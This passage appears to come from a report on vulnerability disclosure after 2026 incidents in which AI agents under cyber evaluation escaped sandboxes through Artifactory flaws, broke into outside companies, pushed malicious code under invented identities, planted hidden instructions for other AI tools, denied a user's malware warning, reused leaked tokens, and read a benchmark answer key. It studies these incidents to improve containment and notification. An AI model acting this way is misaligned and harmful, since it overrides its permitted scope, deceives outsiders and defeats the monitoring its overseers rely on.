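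JFrog's response time depends on which of OpenAI's reports it is measured from. The public records appeared three weeks after the first report. But OpenAI seems to have discovered the July escape only on 19 or 20 July, and if it reported that flaw then, JFrog had a fix within about a week. On 5 August JFrog added that OpenAI had been running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's timeline, in which agents escaped again on 8 July and the two companies were still working on a patch on 21 July. JFrog may have meant the temporary measures of 5 and 6 July, which failed.

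The July release also left some flaws open. JFrog published 25 more records on 12 August, including CVE-2026-66384, which OpenAI says its agents used from 9 July in an attack on its own test infrastructure. A customer who upgraded to version 7.161.15 on 27 July, as JFrog advised, still had that flaw. JFrog already knew of other flaws. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65926* (2026) shows that JFrog reserved a number on 23 July for a minor flaw reported by an OpenAI researcher and published the record with the August batch. Releasing fixes in stages is normal when a vendor receives many reports at once, but customers needed to know that a second round was coming.

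Attackers later exploited flaws in Artifactory. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) records that CISA added three Artifactory flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in September. JFrog had published one of them in July and the other two in August. There is no public evidence that the attackers learned anything from OpenAI's incident, but customers who had not upgraded were in danger.

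JFrog has since become less open about its fixes. According to JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, customers who run their own copies must now log in to get new versions. On 26 October the company released fixes for several high-severity flaws and withheld the CVE details to protect customers who had not upgraded. That may slow attackers, but it makes it harder for a lab to tell whether a new fix concerns the part of Artifactory its sandbox relies on.

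### One flaw or eight

OpenAI reported one zero-day in July, while JFrog reported several. ToolsLib (2026), drawing on the news site BleepingComputer, counted eight CVEs fixed in version 7.161.15 and credited to OpenAI. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*, listed nine. JFrog's own list contains nine flaws fixed in that version, plus four fixed in older releases. it-daily's *JFrog Confirms Zero Day Attack Involving OpenAI Models* noted that neither company had said which of the listed flaws, if any, the agents used.

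The figures conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things. OpenAI's "one" was the flaw its models used to get online before the Hugging Face breach. In its 28 July update, OpenAI said it had also reported other Artifactory flaws, which its models had identified as part of its review. The eight and nine are counts of the flaws JFrog fixed in a single release. Neither is the number the agents exploited. According to OpenAI's August report, they used at least four between May and July, for different purposes. It is not entirely clear from the report how many they needed to get out in July, since it refers in one place to a vulnerability and in another to "zero-day exploits".

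### Why the severity scores looked modest

Vendors rate most flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, with scores of 9.0 or higher classed as critical. JFrog rated eight of the 13 July flaws high, five medium and none critical. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, publishes the individual scores. It lists 6.5 for a flaw that could expose internal services (*CVE-2026-65618*, 2026) and 7.1 for one whose effects it describes as low-level, with no loss of confidentiality (*CVE-2026-65922*, 2026). It lists 8.1 and 8.8 for two others (*CVE-2026-42016*, 2026; *CVE-2026-66014*, 2026). CVE-2026-42016 is one of the flaws that CISA later listed as exploited, but its fix was in an older version of Artifactory, so it may be unrelated to OpenAI's findings.

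A company that treats only critical flaws as urgent could have put off the update based on these scores. But CVSS rates each flaw separately, so its scores can understate the danger of flaws used together. Suppose one flaw in ParcelBox lets a stranger open an ordinary account, and another lets any account holder read the administrator's files. Each might get a moderate score, the first because an ordinary account gives little access and the second because the attacker needs an account first. A stranger who uses both can read the administrator's files.

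JFrog warned in its release notes, ToolsLib reports, that the flaws could lead to a critical attack if someone chained them on a system that allowed anonymous access, a setting that is off by default. Tenable raised its rating for the batch to 9.8 on 3 August (*JFrog Artifactory &lt; 7.111.18*, 2026). That figure is the score for a single flaw, CVE-2026-66014, rather than for the chain, and it assumes that an attacker needs no account.

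The scores also assume a typical installation. In an ordinary office, a package proxy that can be tricked into contacting the wrong website is a moderate problem, because the staff's computers can reach the web anyway. In OpenAI's sandbox, the proxy was part of the containment boundary, so the same weakness could let an agent out. CVSS lets users adjust a score for their own circumstances, but a lab has to know to do this. Persistence also matters. JFrog put the whole chain of events at 3 million hours of processor time, and few human attackers would try combinations of minor flaws for that long.

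### What other labs and affected parties learned

In their published accounts, OpenAI, JFrog and Hugging Face mention no warning to other AI labs before 27 July. A lab might have heard privately, and any lab that was a JFrog customer should have received the upgrade notice. Until then, another lab running cyber evaluations behind Artifactory could have had the same flaw in its sandbox without knowing.

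A lab could have protected itself without a patch or any technical detail by cutting its agents off from Artifactory, as OpenAI did on 20 July, or by pausing its riskiest tests. JFrog had no complete fix, and a wider warning might have leaked, which were reasons to stay silent. But a short private message could have asked labs to disconnect package proxies from cyber evaluations. If it had been as free of technical detail as CERT's DNS survey, it would have revealed little more than OpenAI's public statement did.

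It is also unclear whether an embargo was appropriate at all. CERT/CC's Vultron protocol rules out an embargo once attackers are using a flaw. The agents had used this flaw against a real company, but they were not attackers in the usual sense, and by 20 July OpenAI was shutting the tests down. Coordinated disclosure has no settled answer for a flaw known to have been exploited only by agents in the finder's own tests.

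When the advisories did appear, they were of limited use to a lab. JFrog did not mention AI test environments in its July records, or say that anyone had exploited the flaws. It put that information in its blog post, where it wrote that the flaws could give unintended internet access. In the August update, it added that agents could use even a leftover upload credential as a shared memory. This was probably JFrog's most useful advice for anyone running a sandbox, but an administrator working from the CVE records would have missed it.

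| Who | What they learned | Date | Time from the escape of 8 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog | The first Artifactory flaw | 6 July | 2 days before |
| The public | An AI system had broken into Hugging Face | 16 July | 8 days after |
| Hugging Face | The agents were OpenAI's | 20 July | 12 days after |
| The public | OpenAI's role, without the product's name | 21 July | 13 days after |
| Artifactory customers | The first fixes and CVE records | 27 July | 19 days after |
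| Other labs and the public | OpenAI's full findings, including the missed warnings | 26 August | 49 days after |

Some of the affected parties had no connection with JFrog. OpenAI found that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and said it was notifying the service owners. Agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal said its platform was not compromised. An Artifactory advisory would not have helped these affected parties, because they needed to know what the agents had done with their accounts.

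The CVE records also did not cover the agents' behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AI models coordinated a months-long breakout to hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI told the Black Hat security conference in August that its agents had opened a second channel after the company closed the first. OpenAI's report of 26 August gave other labs more information they could use. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared notes. Other labs could act on this finding immediately by removing tasks that may be impossible. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that two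 outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published findings the same day.

OpenAI's first statement prompted at least one competitor, Anthropic, to review its own past evaluations. But Anthropic learned of the incident when everyone else did.

### OpenAI's outbound disclosure policy

In July 2026, OpenAI already had rules for reporting flaws in other companies' software, set out in the version of its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* dated 22 September 2025. The policy covers flaws that OpenAI comes across while using third-party products, so it applied to Artifactory. A security engineer checks each finding, and OpenAI then reports it privately, preferably to the vendor's security email address or through a private report on the code-hosting site GitHub. The policy sets no fixed deadline for publication.

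OpenAI's policy does not list coordinators such as CERT/CC among its preferred channels, though an earlier version may have. A copy with OpenAI's name and the date 9 August 2025 lists CERT/CC and CISA alongside vendor email and GitHub, but it is hosted outside OpenAI's own domain, so it is weaker evidence than an official text. If it is genuine, OpenAI removed the coordinators from the list within about six weeks, long before the incident. The September text still lets OpenAI share information with CERTs, CISA and similar bodies "in certain circumstances" without the vendor's consent.

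The change probably made little difference to the patch, because Artifactory has only one vendor, JFrog, which answered promptly. A coordinator might have asked who else was exposed, but CERT/CC mostly looks for other vendors with the same flaw and may well not have thought of warning AI labs as a group of users.

The policy would have allowed OpenAI to warn them itself. It permits disclosure without the vendor's agreement given credible evidence of active exploitation, or when disclosure is essential to protect third parties' security. Both conditions arguably held once OpenAI knew what its agents had done to Hugging Face. But the policy does not require such a warning. It also has no procedure for telling other users of the same software how to protect themselves before a fix exists, or for contacting people whose accounts an agent has entered.

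## A fault shared through one contractor: Irregular and its client labs

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its old test transcripts, where it found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. The contractor Irregular ran the test machines, which had an internet connection they were not supposed to have, so the models could get out without exploiting a software flaw. Irregular had also tested models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, and by 18 September all three companies had confirmed similar intrusions.

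On paper this should have been easier to coordinate than the DNS flaw or Log4Shell, because one company knew who all the clients were.

### How one test environment affected four labs

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a startup that the top labs trust to evaluate their most advanced models. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company typically has 48 to 72 hours to test a model before release. In that time it runs thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one other model for comparison.

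One of Irregular's scenarios tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular invented the company and gave the models its name and the internal network addresses of the simulated machines. Staff checked that the name was free but missed a little-known website whose domain matched it. In the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they attacked the real website.

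Several controls had to fail for this to happen. The network was open when it should have been closed, and the name check missed a real domain. Anthropic's instructions falsely said that Claude had no internet access, and they set no limits on where it could look for the flag. OpenAI's models had the same false information about internet access. Nobody was watching the runs closely enough to notice, even though Anthropic's lasted 10 to 34 hours each.

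The companies described the cause differently. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Anthropic cited a misconfiguration too, but also a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. In Anthropic's case, the lab had written the instructions and the contractor ran the network, so someone who checked only the instructions or only the network would have seen nothing wrong. This kind of fault is hard to report as a product flaw because it consists of two organisations understanding the same test differently.

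### Anthropic's three incidents become four

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of these led to intrusions, which Anthropic grouped into three incidents, the earliest from April.

The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a real company with the same name as one Irregular had invented. In four runs, the model took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it recognised at some point that the company was real but continued.

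In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded the target was real.

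By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It was still trying to contact the third.

In September, Anthropic raised the count to four incidents and seven runs. The AI agent it relied on for the first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, which is reviewing the incidents independently. One transcript was from a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

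The recount matters to other labs because a lab that searched its records once in August and found nothing could easily have made the same mistake. The recount also means that models were reaching the internet from Irregular's tests for about six months before anyone noticed.

In the September assessment, Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, neither of which it had mentioned in July. It may have told the affected company earlier, but anyone relying on the public account would have underestimated the damage.

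Anthropic also changed its mind about the models. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the environment was real, the model still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A lab that read only the July post might have closed its network connections without addressing how its models behaved.

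### Who told whom, and when

The delays in the table run from 24 July, when Anthropic identified the first three incidents.

| Date | Event | Days from 24 July |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role in the Hugging Face breach | 3 before |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and halts its cyber evaluations | 1 before |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents | 0 |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations | 3 |
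| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI | 5 |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes | 6 |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes | 11 |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its incident | 12 |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own account | 21 |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents | 56 |

Anthropic and Irregular acted fairly quickly in the first week. Anthropic took a day to find the incidents once it started looking, and three more, including a weekend, to tell Irregular. Irregular took two days to tell OpenAI. OpenAI's own disclosure had prompted Anthropic's search, and eight days after that disclosure, OpenAI learned that it had another incident to investigate. OpenAI (2026) published six days later.

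It is less clear when Meta found out. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the relevant developers in late July. If Irregular told nobody before it heard from Anthropic, Meta learned between 27 and 31 July, five to nine days before it confirmed the incident. Meta confirmed it on the day the story broke in the press. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached a company and changed its internal systems.

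Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter asking for a time-stamped account of the incident, including when Meta had notified the affected organisations. The deadline for a reply was 7 September, but no reply seems to be public. SiliconANGLE reported in August that Meta was still investigating and planned to release more information afterwards. Meta may not have released that information either.

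Irregular has not said when it fixed the fault, only that it did so before the first public disclosure, on 30 July. Anthropic says that neither company knew of the open connection until Anthropic's own review, and it notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular therefore probably fixed the fault within three days of hearing about it. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the company gave few details of what it had fixed.

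### Google's seven weeks of silence

Google's case took much longer to become public. Irregular told Google in late July that Gemini models had broken into three companies in May, according to *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* (Menon, 2026). Google informed the companies and the federal authorities, but said nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

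According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), Google's reason was that "the model acted appropriately". Gemini had stopped once it worked out that the systems were real, and had taken nothing from them. Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for weaknesses and report them to the company concerned. But companies that run bug bounties invite people to test their systems, and these three had not.

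Google's argument is better than that comparison suggests, because Google had told the people who most needed to know, and the fault at Irregular was already closed and public. Other labs mainly missed evidence about model behaviour. Anthropic's research model had also stopped on its own, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack. The three cases in which Gemini stopped are encouraging, but they don't show how often it would stop.

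The silence also misled readers about how many labs the fault had affected. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether other clients had had the same problem. A week later, in the opening summary of its own account, Irregular said it had timed publication to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", though Google had said nothing by then. Further down, Irregular wrote more cautiously that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosure processes. Anyone who read only the summary in August would reasonably have concluded that just three labs were affected.

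### One issue or several

Irregular maintains that the labs all disclosed the same underlying issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario, and that these are "not materially separate incidents". Constantin largely accepts this and argues that the events therefore have more to do with managing suppliers than with what the models can do.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagreed. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He also complained that Irregular had given no dates and that outside readers could not check any of its claims.

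Woodward's argument is more convincing, because the single-scenario explanation does not fit Anthropic's account. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Only one began with the matching company name. Mythos 5 did its damage through a public software registry, and the research model searched the internet for targets.

How Irregular describes the fault affects which records a client lab searches. If Irregular tells the lab that one scenario used the name of a real company, the lab will search the runs of that scenario and miss incidents like those with Mythos 5 and the research model. If Irregular tells it that some test machines had live internet access, the lab will search every run on those machines, which is far more work but would find those incidents.

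Counting by root cause also leaves out the affected parties. Irregular says a few of its customers' models were involved in the incident with the matching name, so more than one lab's model probably attacked the same website. On 27 July, Anthropic notified the organisations it knew of, two days before OpenAI learned that its own model had exploited a site in this way. The site's owner could have spent those two days cleaning up after Claude without knowing to look for traces of another model. Only Irregular could have compared several clients' runs and given the owner one complete account. OpenAI and Irregular have both written that the affected parties were notified, but neither has said by whom or when.

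### What a same-day notice would have changed

If Anthropic had told Irregular on Friday 24 July, and Irregular had told all its other clients the same day, Irregular would have heard three days earlier and OpenAI five days earlier. Anthropic had stopped its own cyber evaluations on 23 July, but nothing public indicates that Irregular's other clients had stopped theirs. With its turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, Irregular could have run a whole set of tests for another lab over that weekend.

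The extra risk was fairly small. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If another lab had run 5,000 of them between Friday and Monday, the expected number of new incidents would have been below 0.5. That is still a lot of risk for an outsider who could be harmed to accept so that disclosure could wait until Monday.

The affected organisations would have gained more, because Claude had taken working credentials from at least two of them, which they could have replaced three days sooner. Anthropic could even have sent a first warning on 23 July, when it was worried enough to stop its tests. A short message asking Irregular to check whether its machines could reach the internet would have been enough, and Irregular could have done so before Anthropic finished its analysis.

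Detection was a far bigger problem here than notification. The April incidents went unnoticed for roughly three months, whereas word took five days to reach OpenAI. A notice on 24 July could not have prevented the intrusions in January, April and May. Even an instant warning would not have uncovered the January incident, because Anthropic's first search missed it, and every lab would still have had to do the slow work of going through its own transcripts.

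The value of a fast notice depends on how early someone finds the fault. If anyone had spotted the open connection in January and told Irregular, the company could have protected all its clients before the spring. Each run lasted roughly ten hours or more, so someone monitoring live would have had a chance to spot the connection, though perhaps too late to stop the first intrusion. Anthropic has since tested new monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, and says they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents.

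### A contractor compared with a library and a cloud provider

Like Log4j's maintainers, Irregular was a shared supplier, but it was in a much better position to warn people. The table compares Irregular with a typical open-source library and cloud provider.

| | Shared library | Cloud provider | Evaluation contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the users? | Often nobody | The provider, from its customer accounts | The contractor, often down to the individual run |
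| Who can fix the fault? | The maintainer writes a fix and each user installs it | The provider fixes its platform; customers fix their own settings | The contractor, sometimes with new instructions from the lab |
| Who is best placed to give notice? | The maintainer, by publishing | The provider, by writing to customers | The contractor, by writing to each client |
| What may delay notice? | Attackers read the notice too | Confidentiality, and doubt about which customers are affected | Confidentiality, and clients' wishes about publicity |

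The main difference from Log4j is that Irregular had a list of its clients and needed only to write to them, whereas Apache had no list of Log4j's users. Anthropic could not easily have notified the other clients on Irregular's behalf, since a lab does not necessarily know which competitors use the same contractor or which tests they have bought.

The drawback is that everything then depends on the contractor, which has an obvious commercial reason to play down its own mistake. If a software vendor is slow to act, a finder can take the problem to CERT/CC, but a lab with doubts about its evaluator has no equally obvious place to go. Anthropic's public statement of 30 July partly filled this gap. It named Irregular, so any client that had not yet heard from the contractor now knew to ask. OpenAI's first statement had not named JFrog. Anthropic also urged other labs to carry out similar reviews.

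Whether Irregular owed its other clients a warning depends on its contracts, which are not public. A typical confidentiality clause could well stop a contractor from revealing that a particular lab's unreleased model had attacked someone, but it would be odd if it also stopped the contractor from telling clients about an error in its own network. Irregular could have told its other clients which machines had internet access and when, and asked them to check specific runs, without mentioning Anthropic. Anthropic could have removed any doubt about whether Irregular was free to warn them by marking its notice TLP:AMBER, which lets the recipient warn its own clients.

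In practice, Irregular told its clients fairly quickly. The clients had more influence over what the public learned. Irregular delayed its post out of respect for their disclosure processes, and one of them did not intend to disclose anything. A contract could require the contractor to warn, within a day, every client that used a faulty environment, and leave each lab to decide what to publish about its own model.

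OpenAI said in August that it would set up clearer processes with its outside testers for incident notification and escalation. Anthropic now requires partners to meet certain conditions before they can run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Each lab can set such terms on its own, but a joint decision to drop a contractor would raise questions of competition law.

Irregular called for clearer ways to share information between organisations and for advance agreement on how to share evidence such as transcripts. It promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, and OpenAI said it would contribute. As of mid-August Irregular had given no publication date, and the paper may still be unpublished.

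### Was this just bad security?

Many security professionals did not think the fault called for a new kind of disclosure. An isolated test machine should not be able to reach the internet, and it is easy to check whether it can. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that this was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". Zack Korman, who runs the security company Embroidery, called Irregular's post "full of excuses".

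The companies concede much of this. Anthropic wrote that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, but argues that monitoring is hard because a cyber evaluation is full of activity that is meant to look like an attack. That is a fair point about judging what a model is doing, but it doesn't explain why nobody noticed internet traffic from a machine that was supposed to have no internet access.

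The Irregular case is weaker evidence than it first appears for the usual argument that a lapse nobody shares will happen again somewhere else. The fault affected four labs, but nobody was keeping it secret. No one knew about it until late July, and Irregular and its clients then dealt with it within days. Better checks in January would have prevented more harm than any disclosure system.

The reply is more convincing for the weeks before Anthropic's review. Anthropic found its incidents within three days of OpenAI's public statement because the statement gave it a reason to look. On 6 July OpenAI reported the Artifactory flaw to JFrog. If it had also sent other labs a two-line message suggesting that they check their tests for internet access, Anthropic might have started its review about two weeks earlier. Irregular would then probably have fixed the fault in the first half of July.

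Fixing Irregular's environment did not protect tests run elsewhere. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) points out that Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face breach, or in an incident with a Kimi model that another company, Frontier Security, was testing with UK AISI's benchmark software. A warning sent only to Irregular's clients would have missed the people running those tests. Their contractors and faults were different, but a warning could have prompted them to check their logs too.

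## Agents that exceed their authorised scope: failures without a patch

In late July 2026, some of UK AISI's agents exceeded their authorised scope when they began targeting outsiders. Unlike Irregular, UK AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, so there was no faulty connection to close and no product to patch. The sandbox held, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack the institute's own systems.

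### The July incident at UK AISI

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the institute's 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44.

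Most of the 19 actions were part of Mythos 5's attempt at a *supply-chain attack*, which targets software that other people will then install. It chose an open-source project on GitHub that it seems to have wrongly connected with the test. It proposed a malicious change to the code and used invented identities to press the project's maintainers to accept it. It also sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI coding tools.

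A human maintainer refused the change. A suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram that Willison reproduced from the technical report. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

While the agent was still running, a GitHub user warned publicly that the proposed change contained malware. The agent denied this from one account and supported the denial from another. The user could not have known from these accounts that they were part of a government test, and so could not alert the organisation able to stop the attack.

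Willison was surprised that UK AISI had used no network sandboxing. He found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given that the safety filters were also off. The institute partly agrees. It had judged open access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### The institute's list of causes

UK AISI gives four reasons in its public report:

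- The agent pursued its goal persistently and kept looking for routes that its operators had not intended.
- The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope.
- Internet access was open, and the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.
- Nobody had specifically told the agent not to use the internet in this way, or not to manipulate people.

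The 35-page technical report lists five possible factors. Out-Law, a legal news service, mentions the disabled safeguards as an example.

The mistake in the prompt doesn't explain every case, because in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. But before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they had also concentrated on tasks that no model had ever solved. Two organisations with different test environments therefore have reason to suspect the same cause, and any other lab can check its own tasks for it.

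The lack of instructions about internet use is also a weaker explanation than it might seem. OpenAI says the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. A human security tester with the same brief would hardly have concluded that strangers on GitHub were fair targets.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, focuses more on the people who set up such tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In her view, talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made the incident possible.

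Researchers at the institute later recreated the evaluation as a simulation to examine the model's role more closely (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

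Mitchell is right that the institute's choices made the incident possible, but the experiments make it hard to attribute the model's behaviour to honest confusion about where it was. Models from other developers produced similar results, so a lab that has never used Mythos 5 still has reason to read the findings.

### Why neither lab could reconstruct events alone

One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The messages included instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and agents in later, separate runs found and followed them.

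In at least one case, GPT-5.6 Sol, while looking for a way into the range, reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left publicly accessible. Such a token works like a password for software. OpenAI does not name the lab, but it was almost certainly Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 was the only other model that overstepped.

UK AISI was running both models, so it had both transcripts and could see that Anthropic's model left a token behind and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol picked it up and used it. Neither lab could have worked this out from its own model's transcript, which would have shown only the token being left or only its use.

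That was partly luck, because a public token works just as well for an agent that another evaluator is testing, and then no single lab or evaluator would have had both transcripts. GitHub might be the only organisation able to connect the two events, since it can see what its accounts do. But CERT/CC's Vultron protocol builds its list of participants mainly from the vendors of affected software, and GitHub's software had no flaw.

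### Who heard, and when

UK AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when general network monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. The team ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. OpenAI learned of the incident on 3 August, and the institute published its report on 4 August.

It is less clear when the others heard. UK AISI told GitHub before publishing, but the institute's public report does not give the date. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had contacted. Anthropic's date does not seem to be public either. According to a reader's summary of the technical report, posted as a comment under *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) on Schneier's blog, the institute "promptly" brought in GitHub, the model developers, the US government's AI testing centre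 (CAISI) and two British cybersecurity bodies. The institute took six days to tell OpenAI.

The wait probably did the two labs little harm. UK AISI had stopped its tests, Anthropic had halted its own cyber evaluations on 23 July, and OpenAI had heard from Irregular on 29 July about a different incident. The wait may have mattered more to other evaluators. UK AISI describes open internet access and disabled filters as common practice, so others could well have been testing the same way that week. People on GitHub who had dealt with the invented identities also had no reason to suspect an AI agent until someone told them.

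### Kimi K3 and the benchmark answers

In another case from the same weeks, the US testing firm Frontier Security used UK AISI's benchmark software to evaluate Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI's staff were not involved. Robinson (2026) explains that the sandbox blocked most of the web, but its *allowlist*, the list of sites an agent may reach, included GitHub for package maintenance. Kimi K3 downloaded the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answer key instead of solving the task.

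Kimi K3 used a connection that the allowlist permitted, so it did not escape, and UK AISI did not run the test. Frontier Security clarified on 8 August that the sandbox had not provided unrestricted internet access. Some reports mistakenly described the incident as an escape from the institute, which is understandable because the firm had itself announced in a headline that Kimi K3 "breaks" the institute's benchmark evaluations. UK AISI had also published an assessment of the model's cyber abilities with CAISI, but that was a separate exercise.

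Kimi K3 harmed no outsider, but it read the benchmark's answers, so its score does not show whether it can do the task. Robinson therefore classes the case as a failure of benchmark integrity and network control, not of containment. One could still call it a mild scope violation, since the testers had opened the connection for package maintenance and the agent used it for something else.

The Kimi K3 case had no affected party to notify, but anyone who had run the same benchmark with GitHub reachable had reason to doubt their scores. The institute was the source of the software, so it would be the natural one to warn them. This makes the Kimi K3 case, though far less serious, closer to ordinary CVD than the institute's own incident was.

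Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that the model lacked guardrails that would have stopped the behaviour. Missing guardrails are unlikely to be the whole explanation. On 21 July, UK AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers could not assume that switching to another model would solve the problem.

### What counts as a fix

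Instead of a patch, a scope violation has several partial remedies, and different organisations control them.

| Remedy | Who can apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions | Whoever writes the task prompt, which may be the lab or the evaluator | The agent may not follow them |
| Tighter network rules | Whoever runs the test machines | Tests become less realistic, and an allowlist can still be too broad |
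| Live monitoring | The evaluator, or the lab if it can see the run | The monitor has to tell an unauthorised attack from an authorised one |
| Retraining | The model's developer | It takes time, and outsiders can't easily confirm that it worked |

Changing the instructions is the easiest remedy, since a tester can do it before the next run. Suppose better instructions made Mythos 5 a hundred times less likely to overstep, an improvement similar to the one OpenAI found with the instructions and software from its public products. It would still overstep in roughly one run in 500, and labs carry out many thousands of runs. Better instructions are worth having, but they can't be relied on to protect outsiders.

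Network rules don't depend on the agent's cooperation, but they make tests less realistic. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. An allowlist is the obvious compromise, but it has to be very specific. Much of Mythos 5's activity took place on GitHub, which testers may well want to leave open for downloading tools. A rule that let agents download from GitHub but not post there would have blocked much of what Mythos 5 did, but it would not have stopped Kimi K3, which only needed to download.

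Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks monitoring was the common failure in the summer's incidents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American. The case for monitoring is strong here because the diagram of Mythos 5's most serious run covers more than 34 hours, plenty of time for someone to step in.

Monitoring may get harder, though. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. If an agent writes that its target is simulated, a monitor may believe it.

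Retraining is the closest thing to a patch, because it would protect everyone who uses or tests the new version. It is also the hardest remedy to verify. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both UK AISI and Anthropic found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagreed about why. Either training had improved the models, or the models were more aware of being tested. In the second case, the improvement might disappear outside a test.

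Newer models don't always behave better. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that developers have enormous commercial incentives to remove this behaviour and still haven't managed it. For now, evaluators would be unwise to wait for a better-behaved model before changing their own set-ups.

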